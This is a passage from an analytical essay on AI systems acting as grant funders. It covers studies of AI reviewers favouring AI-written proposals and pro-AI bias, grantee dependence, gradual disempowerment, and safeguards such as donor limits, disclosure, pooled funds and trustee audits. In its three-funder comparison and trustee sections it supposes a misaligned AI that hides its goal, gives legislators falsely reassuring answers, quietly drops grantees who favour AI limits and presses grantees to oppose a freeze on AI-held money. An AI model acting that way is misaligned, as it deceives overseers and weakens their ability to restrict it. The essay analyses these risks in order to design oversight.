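Liu and colleagues tested something closer to a grant decision. Human researchers and three AI assistants wrote one-page plans for the same eight research projects. Four scientists and two newer AI models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. The scientists gave the human and AI plans almost the same average, about 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans an average of 4.47 and the human plans 3.59, while ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave the AI plans 4.41 and the human plans 3.47. Neither model favoured plans from its own company's model.

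This gap could have a large effect when only the best applications win. Suppose 50 applicants write with AI and 50 without it, the AI group's average score is 0.9 points higher, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the funder supports the top 20, about 19 of the winners will have written with AI, compared with about ten if the averages were equal. This assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the gap holds beyond eight projects. The four scientists also co-wrote the study.

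The AI reviewers favoured AI plans most on clarity and least on whether the methods suited the goal. High marks for clarity may mostly reflect a familiar style. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested whether models would notice flaws added to grant proposals. The models were fairly good at spotting a mismatch with the funding call but largely missed problems with clarity. That experiment used only six proposals and a different family of models, so it is weak evidence about why the AI plans did so well.

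An AI funder might also overvalue work about AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked lists of things to study, invest in or do for a living. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place. This could be good advice, so they also asked the models to estimate salaries. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the estimate by about 10 percent. Actual salaries in the matched jobs were less than 3 percent higher for the AI titles. A grant-maker with this tendency might favour AI policy over housing policy, but it would not necessarily favour groups that like AI over groups that want to restrict it.

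Even with no goals of its own, an AI would choose grantees differently from a human panel. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), six models scored 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual outside reviewers, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.24 with each other. Its correlation with members of the final selection panels was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members. The model was therefore nearly as good a guide to one outside reviewer's opinion as another reviewer was, but a poor guide to what a panel would want. The models were small enough to run offline and saw only part of each application, so stronger models with access to more of the application might come closer.

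These studies suggest that an AI funder would probably favour applicants who write with AI, but they do not show that those applicants have different opinions about oversight. A group that wants strict limits on AI can still use a chatbot for its application, and the advantage would disappear if every applicant did so. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of access to a good model a "gate tax", and the groups most opposed to AI may be the least willing to pay it. The funder would then support fewer of its strongest critics without knowing their views.

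### Effects on human oversight

Even if an AI gained dozens of allies, people might not listen to them. A regulator may not know that a company pays the charity supporting it, but news that an AI was funding policy groups would probably spread quickly. Suppose this made legislators trust the institute less, so its testimony lowered the chance of a freeze by half a percentage point instead of two. The testimony would then be worth $3,000 a year to the institute instead of $12,000. With staff costs of $5,000, the director would testify only if the grants were likely to continue for nearly two more years.

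This protection works only if people can trace the money. The trustees' foundation might have a name that doesn't show where its money comes from, and the grant might pass through another charity.

Groups worried about AI would campaign for the freeze, and nonprofits without AI money would have no financial reason to resist it. In a well-publicized debate, 45 grantees might make little difference. They could matter more in technical decisions that attract little attention, such as how a regulation defines money "held for" an AI system. If only five organizations comment and the AI funds three of them, officials may hear mostly one side. The institute could also help the AI by staying silent, if it would have supported the freeze before it took the money.

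*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry even if no grantee ever testifies for its funder. It argues that institutions serve people largely because they need what people supply. States have depended on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less. Their governments can listen to citizens less, and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

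Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive in the same way if AI systems come to do most of the work and generate most of the tax revenue. This could happen without any AI planning it, because companies would adopt AI to compete and states would adopt it to keep up with rivals, with each step making people a little less necessary.

The argument applies naturally to a nonprofit. Suppose a consumer group gets $800,000 a year from 20,000 members who pay $40 each. If the group ignores their complaints, they can stop paying. If an AI then gives the group another $800,000 a year, it could lose half its members and still have 50 percent more income than before. It would have less reason to listen to the people it represents, even if it never did anything for the AI.

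But an institution can become less responsive to the public without serving its funder. A rentier state can neglect its citizens without doing what its oil customers want, because it can sell to others. The consumer group would be in a weaker position if no other funder would replace the AI's money. The analogy therefore supports the claim that outside money makes institutions less responsive to the public, but the claim that they would serve an AI depends on the third premise.

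People inside an institution can also limit what it does. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian governments need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. The institute's analysts could refuse to sign a misleading report, or they could tell a journalist about it. If AI systems did the analysts' work, that check would be weaker.

One remedy Kulveit and colleagues discuss is restricting AI ownership of assets, which they expect to be mostly a stopgap. Organizations that depend on an AI's money would have a direct interest in opposing such restrictions. Grants could therefore make AI wealth harder to limit just as it was growing.

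*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument about grants depends on less progress than *Gradual Disempowerment* does, since an AI could become a funder long before AI systems did most of the world's work. But if progress stopped at that point, the consequences would also be smaller, because a few dozen dependent nonprofits are much less dangerous than a government that no longer needs its citizens.

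The fifth premise also assumes that the AI benefits from weaker oversight, but under a deal it might not. Redwood Research argues that money in escrow would give an AI a stake in a future where humans remain in control, because it would depend on humans to pay it. An early AI could also lose everything if a successor with different goals took over, so it might fund groups that campaign for strict testing of new models. Those groups could strengthen oversight of later systems while still defending their funder's money.

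So even if the first four premises were true, AI grants would be most likely to weaken efforts to take money away from the AI funder, and would not weaken every kind of oversight.

### The same grants from three funders

To see how much depends on the AI's intentions, suppose three AIs each make the same 45 grants on the same terms. The first is well-aligned, so it wants what its developers intended it to want, including for humans to be able to stop or correct it. The second scores applications because that is its task, and is indifferent to what grantees do and whether it keeps running. The third is misaligned and wants to keep its money until it can pursue a hidden goal.

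| | Well-aligned | Indifferent | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's loss if the freeze passes | $600,000 a year | $600,000 a year | $600,000 a year |
| How the AI chooses later grantees | By how much they help people | By whatever its scoring favours | By how useful they are to its goal |
| What happens if the institute supports the freeze | The AI still renews good work | The AI takes no notice | The AI may quietly decline to renew |
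| What happens if the freeze fails | The AI would still give up the money if asked | The AI keeps money it has no plans for | The AI keeps money it may use against oversight |

The institute has the same reason to oppose the freeze in all three cases, because its budget depends on the grants. A well-aligned AI could therefore create allies even if it didn't want any. Those allies might even help a dangerous system. If they defeated a bill to freeze all AI-held money in order to protect a well-aligned funder, a misaligned AI would keep its money too.

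The AI's intentions would start to matter at the first renewal. Suppose ten of the 45 grantees support strict limits on AI. A misaligned AI could replace two of them at each renewal with groups that oppose such limits. With two-year grants, all ten would be gone after ten years. A well-aligned AI might also replace two grantees each time, but if it ignored their views on AI and chose from applicants with a similar mix of views, about ten grantees would still support strict limits. After one renewal the two funders would be very hard to tell apart, since any funder might drop two grantees out of 45.

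The AI's intentions would also matter in an emergency. Once grantees depended on its money, a misaligned AI that had stayed silent could ask them for help with a single legislative vote, and refusing would put their funding at risk. An indifferent AI would never ask, and a well-aligned one would want its grantees to give legislators their honest opinion.

Legislators could ask the AI whether it objected to the freeze, but a misaligned AI could give the same reassuring answer as a well-aligned one. They would learn more by seeing whether the AI would pay its grantees several years of funding in advance, with no right to take it back. Grantees paid this way would have much less reason to defend the AI, which would be a loss for a misaligned AI but not for a well-aligned one.

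## Ways to limit dependence on one funder

Paying grantees several years in advance can give them less reason to defend a funder. Charities, donors and regulators already use other safeguards, such as limiting one donor's share of a charity's income, adding new sources of income, keeping the donor out of the grantee's decisions and making the funding public. Most safeguards act on only one of the three conditions of dependence: the resource's importance, the funder's freedom to withhold it or the lack of alternatives.

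### Limits on one donor's share

The US tax agency, the IRS, tests how heavily charities rely on a few donors. A charity that fails becomes a "private foundation", which pays tax on its investment income. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, the test covers five years and generally requires at least a third of a charity's support to come from the public. Under the regulation (IRS, 2014), government money also counts as public support, but one donor's gifts count only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support.

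The policy institute receives $10 million over five years, including $4 million from the AI funder. Only $200,000 of that $4 million counts as public support, so whether the institute passes the public support test depends on who gives the other $6 million.

| Source of the other $6 million | Public support | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Small donors only | $6.2 million | 62 percent |
| $2 million from small donors, $1 million from each of four private foundations | $3 million | 30 percent |
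| $2 million from each of three private foundations | $800,000 | 8 percent |

If the institute has only small donors, it passes easily. If 30 percent of its support comes from the public, it misses the threshold, but a charity with at least 10 percent public support can still qualify if it keeps seeking more and other facts favour it, such as a board that represents the public. At 8 percent the institute fails, and after two consecutive years of failure the IRS would treat it as a private foundation.

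The AI funder provides 40 percent of the budget in all three cases, so the test measures how broad a charity's support is but is a poor guide to how hard its largest grant would be to replace. It is also a loose limit, since the institute could get 68 percent of its budget from one funder and still pass if all its other money counted in full.

An AI could also get around the test. Gifts from a publicly supported charity usually count in full, so the $4 million might count as public support if the AI gave it to such a charity and that charity then chose to fund the institute. The regulation treats donors with certain close ties as one person, but its drafters did not have copies of a model in mind. If 22,000 copies each gave a year's pay of $36.50 from separate accounts, the institute would seem to have 22,000 small donors.

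A board could set a stricter limit of its own. If the institute accepted no more than 20 percent of its budget from one funder and raised $1.2 million elsewhere, it could take $300,000 from the AI and would have to refuse $500,000. Testifying against the freeze on AI-held money would then be worth $4,500 a year to the institute instead of $12,000. But the limit would cost the institute a quarter of its budget, and the AI could use the refused money to support more groups. With $36 million a year, it could fund 120 groups at $300,000 each instead of 45 at $800,000. The 120 groups together would have as much to lose from the freeze as the 45, though each would have less reason to act alone.

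### Large gifts without conditions

The regulation lets a charity leave a very large gift out of the public support test if the donor is disinterested, the size was unexpected, and counting the gift would endanger the charity's status. EY's *Donation to community foundation may be treated as an unusual grant* (2025) summarizes a ruling in which the IRS accepted that a very large donation could qualify. A fourth renewal of the institute's grant would hardly be unexpected, so this exception favours one-time gifts, which leave the funder no renewal to decide on.

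The best evidence on such gifts concerns those made by MacKenzie Scott, an American billionaire who had given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations by early 2025. Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mold*, surveyed her grantees for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, and 813 of them (43 percent) replied. The median gift was $5 million, or 77 percent of the grantee's budget for the year before. Scott set no conditions on how or when grantees spent the money.

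A gift that large could leave a charity with programmes it cannot afford once the money runs out. Only 7 percent of leaders foresaw a lot of difficulty in covering continuing costs, and another 21 percent foresaw some. Organizations that received their gift in 2020 had typically spent 60 percent of it by mid-2024. Tax filings show that two years after the gift, grantees had enough in reserve to cover twice as many months of operating costs as similar nonprofits. Ten percent of leaders had turned down at least one grant because it didn't fit their organization's values and strategy.

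The results are stronger evidence about grantees' finances than about their independence. Nobody asked the similar nonprofits how many grants they had refused, so there is nothing to compare the 10 percent with. The study's research questions cover finances, fundraising and impact, but not whether grantees became less willing to criticize Scott. Her team looks for stable finances and experienced leaders before it gives, and Fortune (2025) suggests that this vetting may partly explain why few grantees misused the money. The Center for Effective Philanthropy had received $10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for the study.

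Reserves make a nonprofit less dependent on its next grant. If the institute had $1 million in the bank, enough for six months' spending, it could cover its loss of $600,000 a year for 20 months while it looked for new funders.

A large final gift reduces dependence further, because the grantee has no renewal decision to anticipate. But grantees must believe that the gift is final. Panorama Global's *Understanding MacKenzie Scott's December 2025 Philanthropic Giving* reports that 65 percent of her 186 grants in that round went to organizations she had funded before, up from 18 percent a year earlier. That means about 120 of her 2,000 or more earlier grantees, at most 6 percent, received another gift. Second gifts have averaged more than three times the size of the first. If a charity that once received $5 million thought it had a 6 percent chance of receiving $15 million next year, the expected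 value would be $900,000, more than the institute's annual grant from the AI.

Scott's grantees can reasonably hope for another gift because she is free to give again. An AI's trustees could make grantees more likely to believe a gift is final by ruling out a second one in the trust deed.

### Several sources of income

More sources of income give a grantee alternatives. Khieng and Dahles (2014) surveyed 312 organizations and interviewed leaders of 43 for *Resource Dependence and Effects of Funding Diversification Strategies Among NGOs in Cambodia*. Grants and donations made up about 75 percent of their budgets. One organization that broadcast health information had begun writing proposals on good governance because it could not find enough money for health. Its adviser jokingly called this diversification, but the organization had diversified only its programmes and still depended on donors.

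Organizations that sold goods or services had more freedom. One earned half its budget this way and believed it would not have survived the economic crisis on donors' money alone. But sales could also distract an organization from its purpose. Another ran a restaurant to train disadvantaged young people and help them back into society. It became so focused on the restaurant's income that it reintegrated no trainees for a year.

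Khieng and Dahles rated the risk that money would displace an organization's goals as moderate for both grants and earned income, though they acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement. If they are right, a charity that replaces a grant with sales depends less on its donor but is no less likely to drift from its mission. The institute might find that advice to AI companies was the easiest thing to sell, which would give it a new financial interest in AI legislation.

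Charities can also keep to their missions while depending heavily on grants. In *Negotiating for survival*, Henderson and Lambert (2017) studied four Scottish charities, identified only by invented names, and judged that three had kept to their missions.

| Charity | Income from grants | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North, which supports families of disabled children | 82 percent | Kept its mission |
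| South, which runs play centres for children with additional needs | 68 percent | Drifted |
| East, which brings performing arts to people in care | Over half | Kept its mission |
| West, which runs activities for disabled people | 11 percent | Kept its mission |

North once received 70 percent of its income from a single lottery fund. The fund demanded evidence of results, so North built a system for recording them. These records later helped North set its own priorities, because it used them to find families that no grant covered and then asked other funders to pay for those families.

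South had more varied income than North, but it wanted to grow. It expanded into parts of Scotland that funders preferred and began to serve children without disabilities. To meet a bank's target, it worked with 1,000 schoolchildren, although its chief executive thought 600 would have had a better experience. Ambition seems to have mattered more than the share of income from grants, though four charities are too few to separate their effects. East may also have found it easy to keep its mission, because it aimed to reach "sick or vulnerable" children and its manager said that "vulnerable can mean anything".

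West shows the value of a nonprofit having its own money. It was funded mainly by investments from legacies, and it took no government money because it lobbied the government for better services. Its chief executive preferred ten grants of £2,000 to one of £20,000 because the small funders asked for little more than a letter a year.

If the institute could find a second source of income in its small field, that income would protect it from an AI funder just as it would from a human one.

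### Keeping the funder out of decisions

Some grants bar the donor from running the organization it funds. In 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International (PMI) funded the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. According to Tobacco Reporter's *Foundation commits to end smoking* (2017), PMI was to provide about $80 million a year for 12 years, but the grant terms and bylaws barred it from taking part in the foundation's governance.

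The rules left PMI a good deal of influence over the foundation's purpose. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, a study of news coverage, argues that the foundation was not independent, because PMI's money was contingent on work towards goals that matched the company's agenda. PMI was launching heated tobacco products, and the foundation paid for research on them. If a company has already agreed on an organization's goals, it has less need for a board seat to influence the organization's work.

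*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) compared the foundation's activities from 2017 to 2021 with methods that tobacco and other companies had used to shape science. The researchers found marked similarities, including industry-friendly research. However, they started largely from a list of known methods and looked for matches. Without a similar analysis of foundations that take no tobacco money, it is hard to say how unusual the matches were.

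Many possible partners did not trust the rules. *Heated tobacco products*, a review of the industry's strategy, reports that in January 2018 the deans of 17 North American schools of public health refused to work with the foundation. The World Health Organization rejected it in 2017 and again in 2019, according to *Public health round-up*. The foundation had expected to attract other donors, but PMI was still its only funder in 2023, according to *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a page on Tobacco Tactics, a site critical of the industry. The stigma of tobacco money may have driven other donors away and made the foundation more dependent on PMI. An institute known for taking an AI's money could have the same problem.

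PMI and the foundation ended their agreement in September 2023, less than halfway through the 12 years. PMI's annual payment had fallen to $17.5 million that July, under a quarter of the original figure. A long pledge is therefore much weaker protection than money already received. PMI then made a final payment of $122.5 million, which was enough to keep the foundation going at its current rate until 2029, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International ends funding commitment*. The foundation appointed a new chief executive and in 2024 renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

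The break offers a rough test of why the foundation's work suited PMI. If the foundation had shaped its work to get the next payment, that work should have changed once no more payments were due. Critics see little change. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Name Change Doesn’t Change the Facts* (May 2024) called the work "fully aligned" with PMI's interests. Expose Tobacco's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025) reached a similar view from the foundation's tax return.

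Both critics campaign against the tobacco industry, and projects that began before the break may have continued after it. If the critics are right, though, the more likely causes are the foundation's original goals and the people and grantees it chose to pursue them. Someone who believes that heated tobacco can replace cigarettes would want the same research even without PMI's money.

Rules like PMI's stop a donor from giving orders, but the donor can still choose a suitable grantee at the start and stop funding it later. An AI funder that never gave instructions would already comply with such rules.

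### Disclosure

Disclosure helps other people judge what a grantee says, though it doesn't make the grantee less dependent. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), US charities generally have to report donors who give $5,000 or more, but the public copy of the return omits the names. The IRS can therefore know about a grant when the officials reading the grantee's comments on a regulation don't, as with many of the corporate gifts that Bertrand and colleagues studied. Even the institute's full return might name only the trustees' foundation, not the AI that chose the grant.

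Disclosure can also fail when money passes through an intermediary. In an article about smoking during the COVID-19 pandemic, a doctor declared that neither he nor his research centre had received tobacco industry funding. The journal's *Correction* (2021) states that the centre had grants from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, although he had no funding specifically for the article. He may have considered the foundation separate from the industry because it described itself as independent.

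Full disclosure may not remove the bias either. In Malmendier and Schmidt's gift experiment, telling clients about the gift and the purchase made little difference to what decision makers bought. Unlike those clients, who could do nothing with the information, a legislator can give less weight to an institute's testimony, but it is hard to know how much less.

Suppose an institute without AI money would oppose a bad bill 80 percent of the time and a good bill 20 percent of the time. A legislator who starts out undecided and hears it oppose the freeze should then be 80 percent confident that the bill is bad. Now suppose AI money makes the institute oppose half of the bills it would otherwise have supported. It would then oppose 90 percent of bad bills and 60 percent of good ones, so the legislator should be only 60 percent confident after hearing the same testimony. If the institute discloses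 only that it received the grant, the legislator can't tell how much the money affects its positions, so the legislator's confidence should be somewhere between 60 and 80 percent.

If the same institute supported the freeze, the legislator should give its testimony as much weight as if it had no AI money. The institute would support 40 percent of good bills and 10 percent of bad ones, so the legislator should be 80 percent confident that the bill is good. Disclosure is therefore most useful when a grantee speaks against its funder's interest.

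### Pooled funds

In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and the fund's managers choose the grantees. If the managers keep the donors' names from the grantees, a nonprofit's director cannot soften a report to please a particular donor. Donors also cannot stop funding one grantee without leaving the whole fund.

Suppose the AI gives $36 million of a fund's $60 million a year. If a freeze stopped that money and the managers cut every grant by the same 60 percent, an institute with an $800,000 grant would lose $480,000. A director who didn't know where the fund's money came from would have no reason to defend the AI, but the managers could reveal the source in one letter to grantees before the vote.

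The fund's managers would know that the AI could decline to renew their own funding, so they might avoid groups they expected it to dislike. The managers, rather than the grantees, would then be trying to anticipate what the AI wanted. The AI could also still select for agreement by choosing a fund whose managers already shared its views on AI property.

Grant managers could reduce the AI's influence over which nonprofits get funded by drawing lots among all applicants who met a published standard. The AI could then influence the choice only through the standard, which outsiders could inspect. If the standard required applicants to support property rights for AI systems, for example, the bias would be obvious.

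If a fund hides its donors' identities from grantees, the grantees cannot disclose those donors to legislators, but publishing the names would reveal them to the grantees too. The fund could publish the names after several years, but that would be too late for anyone judging testimony on a current bill. Money from the fund might also count in full as public support, even though most of it came from one AI.

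### What trustees would have to check

Under the proposals for paying AI systems, trustees or other reviewers would check that spending does no harm. Each grant to the institute would probably pass this check, because advising legislators is lawful and useful. To limit dependence, trustees would also have to examine the grants together and over time.

Anyone trying to limit a nonprofit's dependence on an AI funder would need to know how much of the nonprofit's budget the AI provided and how the nonprofit would manage without that money. They would also need to add up the grants from all copies of the model, including those made through any trusts that held money for the copies, and compare the total with what other funders gave in the same field.

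Trustees should also look at which grantees the AI stops supporting. Suppose ten of its 45 grantees favour strict limits on AI, and at the first renewal it drops two of those ten. If it chose two of the 45 at random, the chance that both would favour strict limits is about 1 in 22, so this result is weak evidence of bias. If it replaces them with groups that oppose limits and then drops two more of the remaining eight, the chance of both results under random selection is about 1 in 800. The trustees would have to record each grantee's views before its first grant, or they could miss the pattern. They would also have to rule out innocent explanations, such as poor work by all four groups.

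A guaranteed final year of funding for every group that the AI dropped would make grantees less afraid of losing a renewal and make it safer for them to publish unwelcome reports. If the AI dropped two grantees every two years, the guarantee would cost $1.6 million, or 2.2 percent of the $72 million the AI gave in that time. Grantees would still have as much reason to oppose a freeze, which would stop the final payments along with all 45 grants. To weaken that reason, trustees would have to place a full year's grants, or $36 million, with an independent body in advance.

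The trustees might need checking too. If their salaries came from the AI's money, a freeze would end their jobs, giving them as much reason to oppose it as any grantee. A regulator could appoint an outside auditor to review the pattern of grants and require the trust to pay the fee in advance, so the auditor would lose nothing by reporting that the AI should no longer choose who receives the money.
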